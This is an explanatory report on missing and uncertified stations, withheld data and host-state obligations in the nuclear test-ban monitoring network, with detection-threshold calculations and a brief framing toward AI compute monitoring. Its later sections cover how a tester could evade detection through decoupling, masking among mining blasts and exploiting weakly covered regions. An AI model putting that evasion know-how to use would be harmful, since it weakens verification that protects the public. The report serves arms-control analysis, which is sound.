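# Missing stations and withheld data in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, and what they suggest for AI monitoring

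## The test-ban monitoring network and the stations missing from it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, its negotiators specified a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, the International Monitoring System (IMS). A Preparatory Commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, builds and runs the network. The treaty is still not in force, but most of the stations exist and send data every day. Others are unbuilt, are finished but not approved, or worked for years and then stopped sending data. The Commission has dealt with such gaps for thirty years. An agreement to monitor the computing used for artificial intelligence would probably have similar gaps, because some countries would stay outside it and some data centres would go undetected.

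### What the treaty bans and why it is not in force

Article I of the treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The ban covers explosions in every environment and for every purpose, including peaceful ones. It applies to explosions of any size, as CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out. However, any monitoring network misses explosions below some size.

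The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists at the time. The rule keeps the ban from starting without the countries best placed to make nuclear weapons, and it gives each of the 44 a veto. The nine that have not ratified the treaty, according to CTBTO's July leaflet (CTBTO, 2026), are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either.

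Elsewhere support is close to universal. The treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications in August 2025, and 188 and 179 by July 2026. Tonga accounts for both additions. It completed its ratification on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Because Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer.

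For now, the network is the main working part of the verification system. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, in which a team would search the site of a suspected nuclear test, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force.

### How a signal reaches a government

The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, which measure vibrations in the ground. The 11 hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, where one deep layer of water can carry it for thousands of kilometres. The 60 infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. The 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also meant to detect noble gases, which can escape from an underground explosion. The 16 laboratories analyse samples from the radionuclide stations. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show where and when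 something released energy, but evidence that it was a nuclear explosion has to come from the radionuclide stations and laboratories.

The treaty divides the seismic stations into 50 primary stations, which send data to Vienna continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request, usually to help locate an event that the primary stations have detected. The two groups are also funded differently. For auxiliary stations, CTBTO pays to authenticate and transmit the data, but the host state pays for operation and maintenance, including physical security. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose station does not belong to a larger national or scientific network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping to pay these costs.

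Equipment at the sensor embeds a digital signature in the data so that recipients can check that they are authentic, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*. A network of satellite, cellular and land links then carries the data in near real time to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software there combines detections from different stations into an initial list of candidate events. In 2025 a working group of the member states approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce this list. Human analysts review the list and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

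The IDC sends both the raw data and its own analysis to the States Signatories, which are all the states that have signed the treaty, whether or not they have ratified it. After a suspected nuclear explosion, they receive the location, time, depth and magnitude within hours, and any radionuclide findings later. Governments are responsible for judging whether someone broke the ban, and many have only recently acquired the means to do so. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre. A signatory that withholds data from a station on its soil therefore withholds them from 187 other governments as well as from the IDC.

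The network detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

### The official count, and what changed in 2026

Building a station takes a site survey, installation and certification by the Commission. In the CTBTO's annual report, a station counts as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can begin, and as certified once it meets all the technical and operational criteria. The status of the 321 stations on 31 December 2025 was as follows.

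| Station type | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| All stations | 293 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 321 |

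Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified, bringing the total to 307 of 337 facilities. The noble gas equipment was much less complete than the rest. Of the 40 planned systems, 32 were in place and 26 were certified.

The July announcement about Tonga, reprinted in full in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), still gives the total as 307, so it did not grow in the first half of 2026. The next addition came on 5 October, when the Commission certified IS54, an American infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica. IS54 had been sending data since March. Its certification brought the number of certified stations to 294, leaving 27 uncertified. It was also the last station the United States was obliged to provide, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring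 system*.

The work at Palmer suggests why a willing and wealthy host can take thirty years to complete a station. The university's engineers shipped about eight tons of instruments and supplies to the Falkland Islands for loading onto a polar cargo vessel, and crossed the Drake Passage themselves in a 77-foot sailboat. Because resupplying fuel would be difficult, they designed the station to run on solar panels and batteries, using half as much power as other stations.

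Another event in 2026, the repair of the hydroacoustic station HA8, improved the network without changing the count of certified stations. HA8 is off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean and has two sets of underwater microphones, one north of the island and one south. In March 2014 the cable to the northern set broke 189 kilometres from shore, but the southern set kept working. A cable ship repaired the break, and on 17 June data arrived from the northern set for the first time in twelve years, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. All 11 hydroacoustic stations now work in full, which no other part of the network has achieved. HA8 had been certified since 2000 and remained certified throughout the outage.

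### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gaps in the network are unbuilt stations. There have been 19 of these since October 2026, counting IS15 in China, which is under construction. The Commission is negotiating contracts for five others, and work on the remaining 13 has not begun.

Eight more stations are installed but not certified: four in China, two in Iran and two in Saudi Arabia. The record does not support reading obstruction into every such case. France installed IS25 in Guadeloupe in 2009, and the station was still awaiting certification a decade later, according to the conference abstract *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. It must have been certified since, because the end-2025 table shows no infrasound station as installed but uncertified. An uncertified station may also be able to send data, as IS54 did for half a year.

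Certified stations can stop sending data. HA8's northern half is the longest case with a purely physical cause. Among the shorter cases, two auxiliary stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations only in 2025, and the Commission expected to do more work on the other Indonesian stations in 2026. A host government can also cause a gap by withholding data, and given their histories, it is fair to ask whether China, Iran and Russia have done so. The statistics record both a broken cable and a political decision as missing data, so finding the cause takes separate evidence about the station.

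The most common gap is an interruption, in which a working station loses hours or weeks of data and then recovers. Causes include power failures, worn-out detectors and spare parts held up in customs. In 2025 the Commission gave maintenance or technical support to more than 130 stations and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it. Those stations include some in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, which nobody suspects of hiding nuclear tests. Most of the trouble seems to be at the sites rather than in the links to Vienna. Those links were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, but the figure rises to 99.6% if sites with long power cuts or maintenance work are excluded.

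### How much the certified stations send

Data availability is the share of the data expected from a station that reaches the IDC in usable form. The CTBTO's background document gives averages for 2024, for certified stations only. Multiplying each average's shortfall from 100% by the number of stations gives a rough count of whole stations lost for a year. This simplifies by treating all stations as equal.

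| Station type | Certified at the end of 2024 | Average data availability, 2024 | Shortfall, in whole stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 87.82% | 5.5 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 84.14% | 17.4 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 84.52% | 1.7 |
| Infrasound | 53 | 97.54% | 1.3 |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 73 | 95.53% | 3.3 |

The shortfalls at the certified stations add up to the equivalent of about 29 stations. Another 29 of the 321 stations were uncertified at the time. On this crude measure, the network lost about as much data from certified stations as from uncertified ones, so counting all 292 certified stations as fully working would have missed half of the gap. The noble gas systems, which are not in the table, averaged 87.32%.

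The Commission describes these levels as high, which is fair for equipment on remote islands and in deserts. But all the averages are below the network's own standard, which according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks is that each station should be online at least 98% of the time. The infrasound average is within half a percentage point of that.

The auxiliary seismic stations, which their hosts pay for, have the lowest figure and account for more than half of the total shortfall. That fits the complaint about costs but does not prove it, since the hydroacoustic stations, which the Commission looks after itself, are almost as low. HA8 explains part of the hydroacoustic shortfall, but even counting it as one entire lost station out of 11 would explain only about nine of the fifteen missing percentage points.

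An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An availability of 84% could mean that every auxiliary station was down for one day in six, or that 17 of them sent nothing all year while the rest ran perfectly. Neighbouring stations would usually fill the gaps in the first case. In the second, some regions would have had weaker coverage all year, and a government planning a secret test might know which regions those were.

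### Whose stations are missing

CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019), from March of that year, is the last complete list that shows each station's condition. Stations in Argentina, China, France, Niger and Russia have been certified since, and the 28 still uncertified match the official table for the end of 2025 in the number of each type. One certification is inferred, because the totals require one further radionuclide station to have been certified. That station is most likely RN2 in Argentina, but one of the radionuclide entries below could be wrong. Without IS54, the list has 27 stations. In the station codes, PS means primary seismic, AS auxiliary seismic, IS infrasound and RN radionuclide.

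| Host | Position on the treaty | Stations without certification | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Holdout, signed | AS20, AS21, AS22, AS23, IS15 | Four built, IS15 under construction |
| Iran | Holdout, signed | AS46, AS47, IS29, RN36 | Two built, two not |
| Egypt | Holdout, signed | PS16, AS29 | Not built |
| Pakistan | Holdout, not signed | PS29, IS38 | Not built |
| Saudi Arabia | Not signed, not in Annex 2 | PS38, AS96 | Built |
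| Nepal | Signed, not in Annex 2 | AS68 | Not built |
| Central African Republic | Ratified | PS11, IS12 | Not built |
| Brazil | Ratified | RN12 | Not built |
| Ethiopia | Ratified | RN25 | Not built |
| Libya | Ratified | RN41 | Not built |
| South Africa | Ratified | RN62 | Not built |
| United Kingdom | Ratified | RN69 | Not built |
| No host assigned | None | PS20, AS39, IS28, RN35 | Not built |

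Artur Frantz, Abdul Moiz Khan and Ashika Prasad, in a volume of fellowship papers from CTBTO (2026), describe Egypt, Iran and Pakistan the same way. But they credit China with 11 certified facilities, which is inconsistent with the official totals. The table for the end of 2025 lists seven auxiliary stations as installed but uncertified, and that count must include China's four.

Holdout states account for 13 of the 27 missing stations. Four more have no host, and three belong to Saudi Arabia and Nepal. The other seven, about a quarter of the total, are in countries that have ratified the treaty and do not object to it.

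The Central African Republic ratified the test-ban treaty in 2010, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Central African Republic*, and is to host a primary seismic station and an infrasound station. CTBTO announced under Lassina Zerbo, who led it until 2021, that construction of both would begin as security in the country improved. Neither station is certified today. Michel Nambobona of the national data centre in Bangui has given a conference presentation on the difficulties delaying the stations, which had also held up the data centre's new building.

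Libya ratified in 2004. Its one station, for radionuclides at Misratah, is still only planned. According to CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, the facility agreement, which would legally allow the Commission to build and service the station, has not yet been concluded. On the Libyan side, Sasi's *Introduction to the Libyan contribution to the Verification regime of the CTBTO* asks for more help, in the form of training for the people who would run the station.

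In official statements about the network, "hosts" often means only that the treaty assigns the country a station. CTBTO's *Ethiopia ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2006) stated that Ethiopia "hosts" a radionuclide station at Filtu, but thirteen years later the station list still showed it as planned.

Brazil, South Africa and the United Kingdom all run other stations without difficulty, so poverty and insecurity do not explain their gaps. The United Kingdom has 12 of its 13 facilities certified and helped pay for the repair of HA8. South Africa's radionuclide laboratory was certified in 2019. Brazil lacks one station and its laboratory. Some of these gaps may close within a few years, since four of the seven missing radionuclide stations were in contract negotiations at the end of 2025.

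Nearly all the missing stations in states that have ratified the treaty are radionuclide stations. Five of the seven missing radionuclide stations are in such states, three of them in Africa, where only seven are planned (CTBTO, 2025). Of the fifteen uncertified seismic stations, nine are in China, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan, and only one, in the Central African Republic, is in a state that has ratified. Seismic stations matter most for detecting an underground test, so a bare count of missing stations understates the holdouts' share of the problem.

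But a country can stay outside the treaty without leaving a gap in the network. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and all 32 of its facilities are certified. The United States signed in 1996 but never ratified, and all 38 of its facilities have been certified since October. Israel's three are also certified. The treaty assigns no facilities to India or North Korea.

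## Why a host state may stop sending data before the treaty is in force

The treaty does not yet oblige any host state to send station data to Vienna, because treaty duties start only at entry into force. This applies to the United States, Russia and Israel, which all run certified stations, and also to Australia and Germany, even though they have ratified the treaty. Until then, only a facility agreement with the Preparatory Commission can oblige a host to send data. Fewer than half of the host states have one in force, and the Commission's model agreement contains no penalty for a breach.

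### What the treaty will require of a host

Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) requires each party to set up the facilities and communications it needs to take part in verification, to provide data from its IMS stations, and not to interfere with the verification system. Host states own and operate the stations, but the network comes under the authority of the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that will replace today's provisional one.

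The Protocol, which is part of the treaty, legally requires host states to send continuous data from primary seismic stations and data on request from auxiliary ones. Hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations must provide data under "agreed procedures", with details to be set out in operational manuals. A host must also let the Secretariat check its equipment and communication links, and must agree to any changes needed to meet the requirements. Paragraph 23 of the Protocol, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The International Monitoring System and International Data Centre Functions*, requires the IDC to notify those responsible immediately if a station falls below the agreed level of performance.

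The treaty also commits the future organisation to pay for building and running most stations, but only to the extent that the host has agreed to provide data from them. This gives the organisation some leverage over a host that values the money, but less where the host pays the running costs, as with auxiliary seismic stations.

Article IV lets a party protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. A government might cite that clause if, for instance, its seismic records revealed military activity nearby. The argument looks weak for a station listed in the treaty, since the station's purpose is to record vibrations.

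### What could happen to a party that withheld data

If a party switched off a primary seismic station after the treaty entered into force, the Secretariat would first consult the host. If that failed, it would have to inform the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected parties. Another party could also raise the matter as possible non-compliance, and the Council could then ask the host to correct the problem by a deadline. That decision would normally need a two-thirds majority of all the members, or 34 votes. If the host missed the deadline, the Conference of all the parties could restrict or suspend the host's rights and privileges under the treaty. It could not expel the host, because Article II forbids depriving a party of its membership. The Conference could also bring the case to the attention of the United Nations.

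The International Court of Justice adds little to this, because under Article VI a dispute can go to the Court only if both sides consent. The Conference or the Council may also ask for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it.

Article V also provides for collective measures, which could include sanctions, but only for breaches of the treaty's "basic obligations", the title of Article I, which bans nuclear explosions. A party that withholds data breaks Article IV, so on a plain reading it would not face collective measures. The consultation and clarification procedure, in which a party must answer another's questions within 48 hours, also concerns the basic obligations. On-site inspections are only for establishing whether a nuclear explosion has taken place and, where possible, who was responsible, so nobody could request one to find out why a station had stopped sending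 data.

An inspection might still follow if something suspicious happened near the silent station. The state requesting it could rely on data from other IMS stations or from its own satellites and seismometers. At least 30 members of the Council would have to approve the request within 96 hours. The missing data would make the case harder to prove, though the silence might persuade some members to vote for an inspection.

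Replacing a station that stopped sending data would be difficult too. The head of the Secretariat could arrange a temporary replacement for a year, renewable for another, but only if the states directly affected agreed. The same condition applies to changing a station's location or the state responsible for it.

None of these remedies can be used until China, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all ratified the treaty. The most difficult hosts will therefore have accepted the duty to send data before anyone can enforce it. Of the hosts with missing stations, only Saudi Arabia and Nepal could still be outside the treaty then, because neither is an Annex 2 state. A party could later withdraw by giving six months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

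### What the 1996 resolution says about hosts

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes the Commission responsible for having the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. The Commission is to supervise technical testing of the network and, until the network is formally commissioned, its "provisional operation as necessary". The resolution gives these tasks to the Commission and does not require any host to send data, or even to build a station. The only penalty it sets is the loss of voting rights for a signatory more than a year behind with its contributions, so a signatory that pays in full can withhold all its data and still vote.

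States can disagree about what "as necessary" requires. Those that want the network to run at full capacity can argue that nobody can prepare it without operating it, especially since Article IV requires it to be able to verify the ban from the day the treaty enters into force. A reluctant host can reply that preparation does not require continuous data from every station for thirty years. Iran's insistence on the Secretariat's provisional role fits this narrower reading.

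Operating the equipment provisionally is different from applying the treaty provisionally, which would make some of the treaty's duties binding before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally for decades.

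In *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2008), Aust, Asada and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in the negotiations, considered whether the test ban could also be applied provisionally. They accepted that much of the treaty arguably already was, since the network was running. But they held that, in the strict formal sense, nobody could use the network to verify the treaty before entry into force. They saw little benefit in going further. States that had ratified could not take over the network by themselves, because the United States, China and others that had not ratified were helping to pay for it and would be unlikely to agree.

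According to the same paper, some members of the Commission, including China, would not provide all their possibly sensitive data before the treaty entered into force, because they did not want other states to benefit from the network without being committed to the treaty. The resolution does nothing to prevent a host from withholding data for the same reason.

### What a facility agreement adds

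A facility agreement can create the duty that the resolution does not. It can also be fairly informal, since the title of CTBTO's *Annex 5, Model arrangement* (1998) allows for an exchange of letters, a memorandum of understanding or an agreement. CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2022) is the fuller model text.

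Most of its 22 articles deal with practical matters. The two sides consult at least 14 days before a Commission team arrives. The host issues visas as quickly as possible, but it may refuse individual team members and inspect the team's equipment. The Commission pays no customs duties or direct taxes. These clauses matter because the organisation delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, according to CTBTO. Equipment for permanent installation becomes the host government's property as soon as it enters the country, so the Commission would have no claim to it if the host later stopped cooperating.

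Article 14 requires the host to operate, maintain, guard and calibrate the station, provide utilities, and keep data and samples for at least seven days. The host must also transmit the data to the IDC, directly or through another point such as its national data centre. When a problem occurs, it must notify the Commission, describe the problem and estimate how long the repair will take. A host with an agreement must therefore explain to the Commission why a station has stopped sending data, which would help to distinguish a technical fault from a political decision.

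"Shall transmit" expresses a firm obligation. Elsewhere the model agreement requires only "all reasonable efforts" from a host, for example in getting local bodies to cooperate. A government that deliberately withheld data from a certified station would therefore seem to be in breach. But Article 14 applies only once the station is certified and the Commission has adopted a budget for running it. The host of a finished but uncertified station would not yet have to transmit anything under this article, so delaying certification would delay the duty. The phrase "as necessary" appears again, applied to the station's provisional operation.

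Enforcement is weaker still. Article 19 requires the two sides in a dispute to consult, after which either may ask the Commission for advice and assistance, even though the Commission would already be one of the two sides. The model agreement provides for no arbitrator, court or sanction. It also has no clause for early termination, since it is meant to last until the host concludes a new agreement with the permanent organisation. A host that stopped transmitting would therefore be breaking a legal commitment that was still in force, but nobody could compel it to comply. Russia, whose agreement has been in force since 2006, describes its transmission of data as voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the model agreement, although Russia's signed agreement may differ from it.

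### How many hosts have an agreement

At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed a facility agreement, and 42 of the agreements were in force. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st signatory in March 2026, according to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*. The 42 states with an agreement in force host about 55% of the network's facilities. Another nine, including Italy and Portugal, host about 6% and have signed agreements that are not yet in force. The list shows no signed agreement for the other 38.

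In 2008, Aust and colleagues put the share of signatory hosts with agreements much higher, at more than 90%. They may have counted more limited arrangements, such as letters covering a site survey. If so, some of the 38 have made narrower written commitments.

Whether a state has an agreement is a poor predictor of whether it sends data. The United States, Germany and Japan have none, and neither do China, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Central African Republic has had an agreement in force since 2010 but still has no certified station.

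Signing an agreement is more closely connected with whether stations get finished. Of the 23 uncertified stations that have an assigned host, 19 are in states that have not signed an agreement, although those states host only about 39% of the network. Signing would not necessarily have got the stations finished, because a government that does not want a station has little reason to negotiate terms for running it.

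### Does signing the treaty already forbid withholding data?

A signatory without a facility agreement might still have duties under general international law. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. International lawyers widely regard Article 18 as customary law, so it would also bind the United States and Iran, which have not ratified the Convention.

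The article clearly matters for nuclear tests. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT, and the Council noted their statement in Resolution 2310. Edward Kendall, Larisa Saveleva and Yue Yuan, in CTBTO's 2026 volume of fellowship papers, take this to confirm that all signatories must refrain from testing even before the treaty is in force.

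The argument is harder to extend to data. In favour of extending it, the preamble describes the goal as a ban that is "effectively verifiable", and Article IV requires a working verification system when the treaty enters into force. If enough hosts withheld their data, the ban would take effect without one.

The treaty's wording, however, suggests that withholding data before entry into force does not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Article II lists achieving the object and purpose separately from carrying out the provisions on verification. Article V links damage to the object and purpose with breaches of the basic obligations, meaning the ban itself. "Defeat" is also a demanding standard. Switching off one station can be reversed, unlike a nuclear test, and leaves most of the network working. If signing alone created a duty to send data, states would be bound early by an obligation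 that the treaty postpones until entry into force.

Withholding data from a few stations therefore probably does not breach Article 18. Dismantling them, or a coordinated shutdown by several large hosts, would come closer to a breach.

Even the duty not to test may not bind a signatory indefinitely, because Article 18 stops applying once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join the treaty. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, announced that the United States would not seek ratification but would continue to support the Commission, the IMS and the IDC. It is debatable whether that made such an intention clear, because the Review set out one administration's policy and was not a formal notice to the other signatories. Russia has withdrawn its ratification but remains a signatory and says it is keeping to its moratorium on testing, so it probably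 still has a signatory's duties. Either government could end its duties under Article 18 by formally renouncing the treaty.

States that have ratified could object instead that, after thirty years, entry into force has been unduly delayed and Article 18 no longer binds them. They would then have a weaker legal tie to the treaty than a signatory that never ratified, whose duty has no such time limit.

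### How a non-signatory can host a station

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without that state's consent, so its list of stations does not oblige Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which have not signed, to host the stations allocated to them. The drafters allowed for hosts outside the treaty. The Protocol refers to a "State Party or other State hosting" facilities, and Article II lets the future organisation conclude agreements with "other States". The 1996 resolution already gives the Commission a general power to enter into agreements. A non-signatory can therefore accept a station by signing a facility agreement, without accepting the ban on testing. Saudi Arabia's two stations reached the installation stage without a signed agreement.

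A non-signatory host would get less in return than a signatory does, because it would have no right to data from other countries' stations and no vote in the Commission. Artur Frantz, Abdul Moiz Khan and Ashika Prasad, in the same CTBTO volume, argue that hosting is a cheap investment for both, pointing to the equipment, training and data it brings.

The table sets out a host's position in each situation, assuming that its agreement follows the model text.

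| | Non-signatory without an agreement | Signatory without an agreement | Signatory with an agreement in force | Party after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | China, Iran, United States | Australia, Russia | None yet |
| Must it help to establish its stations? | No | No | Yes, for the work listed in the agreement | Yes |
| Must it send data? | No | No | Yes, once the station is certified and the Commission has budgeted for it | Yes |
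| Must it explain a silence? | No | No | Yes, once the duty to send data has begun | Yes, if the Secretariat or the Council asks |
| Must it give staff access to check equipment? | No | No | Yes, under procedures worked out with the host | Yes |
| Must it refrain from nuclear tests? | Not under this treaty | Yes, unless it has made clear that it will not join | Yes, unless it has made clear that it will not join | Yes |
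| Has it a right to other hosts' data? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What can others do if it withholds data? | Use diplomacy | Use diplomacy and raise it in the Commission | Consult, then seek the Commission's advice | Set a deadline, suspend its rights, refer the case to the United Nations |

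## How much detection is lost when a station is missing

The effect of a missing station on detection depends mostly on how many other stations can record signals from the same place. On average worldwide, today's gaps in the primary seismic network probably raise the yield of the smallest detectable explosion by about a quarter. In a region with few stations, several gaps together can raise it threefold or more. As stations drop out, analysts may also lose the ability to tell an explosion from an earthquake well before the network stops detecting such events.

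### How seismologists calculate a detection threshold

A network's detection threshold at a given place is the size of the smallest event it can detect there with a stated probability at a stated number of stations. Studies of the IMS often require a 90% probability at three or more primary stations, because three are enough to estimate a location. They express size as body-wave magnitude (mb), which is measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior and increases by one unit when the waves are ten times as large.

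The calculation starts with the event's size and its distance from each station. Seismic waves weaken as they spread, but they lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the event, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Stations in other countries, and even on other continents, can therefore make up for some of the data that a host country withholds.

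Detection also depends on the noise at each station. The ground is always moving slightly, and a signal typically has to be about three times as large as that background motion to be detected. Gaebler and Ceranna (2021), in *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network*, used noise measurements from 2013 to estimate what the IMS could detect. A station on the Cook Islands was about 25 decibels noisier than one in Antarctica. This means its background motion was about 18 times as large, so an event at the same distance would have to be about 1.25 magnitude units larger for the island station to detect it.

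Their formula for the smallest magnitude *m* that one station can detect at a given place is

*m* = log₁₀(*S* × *V* / (*T* × √*N*)) + *C*

where *V* is the noise, *S* the required ratio of signal to noise, *T* the period of the wave, *N* the number of sensors and *C* a correction for distance. The number of sensors matters because many primary stations are arrays, which spread a group of sensors over an area. Adding the recordings together strengthens the signal and cancels part of the noise. In theory an array of 25 sensors detects waves a fifth as large as a single sensor can, which lowers its threshold by 0.7 units. The gain is smaller in practice, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026).

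Gaebler and Ceranna divided the globe into 259,200 cells and calculated *m* for every station and cell. If three stations must detect an event, the network's threshold in a cell is the third-lowest value of *m*. Removing a station raises that threshold only if the station is one of the three most sensitive for the cell, in which case the threshold becomes the fourth-lowest value.

That method treats detection as all or nothing, but noise and signal strength vary, so a station detects some events of a given size and misses others. NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009) estimated stations' detection capability from ten years of IDC bulletins. Researchers at NORSAR, a research institute that serves as Norway's national data centre, calculated how much smaller each event recorded by a station could have been and still stood out from the noise. For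 ARCES, an array in northern Norway, and a region of China about 6,300 kilometres away, the smallest detectable magnitude averaged 3.55. Including the events that ARCES had missed raised the estimate to 3.67, because a station records the faintest events only when conditions are unusually good.

### Losing one station of five, or one of ten

The last step combines the stations' separate chances of detection. Suppose that an explosion has a 0.6 probability of being detectable at each of five stations, and that the network needs three detections. The chance of success is the sum of the chances that exactly three, exactly four or all five stations detect it:

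10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Losing one of five stations lowers the chance of detection by 21 percentage points, to 0.48. In a denser network of ten stations, losing one lowers it by only about one point, from 0.988 to 0.975.

Losing one station of five raises the network's detection threshold by about 0.13 magnitude units, and losing one of ten raises it by about 0.04. The threshold rises because each remaining station must be more likely to detect the event. For the network to have a 90% chance of success, each station needs a 0.75 chance of detecting the event if there are five stations, and a 0.86 chance if there are four. The magnitude estimates use NORSAR's assumption that a station's threshold varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.35 units.

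This example assumes that the stations succeed or fail independently, and that they are equally good. Real stations often fail together. A large earthquake can drown out signals at many of them, and a government can switch off all its stations at once. Adding stations therefore protects a real network less than the example suggests.

Larger explosions usually register at many more stations than are needed to detect them, so losing several stations would not have hidden either of North Korea's first two nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield below one kiloton and a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 IMS stations recorded it, 14 of them primary. The second, in 2009, had a magnitude of 4.5, and 61 stations recorded it.

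### From magnitude to yield

Governments care about yield, which seismologists estimate from magnitude. For explosions in hard rock or below the water table, with the device in close contact with its surroundings, the National Research Council gives this relation for eastern Kazakhstan, northern India and China's test site at Lop Nor:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. In Nevada the rock absorbs more of the waves' energy, so the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45. An explosion there has a smaller magnitude than one of the same yield at Lop Nor.

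The slope of 0.75 comes from past tests above about one kiloton, which engineers buried deeper as the yield increased. The slope is 1.0 for explosions at a fixed depth. The Council also uses 1.0 below magnitude 4, because a tester would probably bury a very small device deeper than the old pattern implies. Using 1.0 gives larger, more cautious estimates of yield. With this slope, a magnitude of 3.4 corresponds to about 90 tonnes in regions such as North Korea and large parts of China, where waves travel efficiently, and to about 220 tonnes in regions such as Iran, where they travel less efficiently.

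With a slope of 0.75, if the threshold is 0.25 units higher, a tester could set off an explosion about 2.2 times as large without crossing it. If the threshold is 0.5 units higher, the explosion could be about 4.6 times as large. With a slope of 1.0, the factors are 1.8 and 3.2.

A tester could also weaken the signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the wall and presses on the rock less violently, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The National Research Council considers decoupling and hiding a test among mining explosions the only ways to cheat worth serious discussion, apart from keeping the test very small. According to a National Academies summary, a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of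 detection by the IMS at 10% or less.

A cautious tester would care more about that 10% level than the usual 90% threshold. In the five-station example, the two are about half a magnitude unit apart. The network does not reliably detect explosions between those levels, but the tester would still risk detection.

### What studies of the real network found

The smallest published losses are averages over the whole world. NORSAR's *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002) compared the network of July 2001, when 35 primary stations were operating, with the planned 49 (the fiftieth had no agreed location). The missing stations raised the detection threshold by only 0.06 magnitude units on average, which the researchers attributed to most of the sensitive arrays already being in place. In southwest Asia, however, the increase was 0.47 units. These figures are uncertain because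 the researchers had to assume noise levels for stations that did not exist yet.

By late 2007, 38 primary stations were sending data. A NORSAR map in the National Research Council's report shows a detection threshold of magnitude 3.8 or lower everywhere, and of 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa. Completing the network would have lowered the threshold by 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean.

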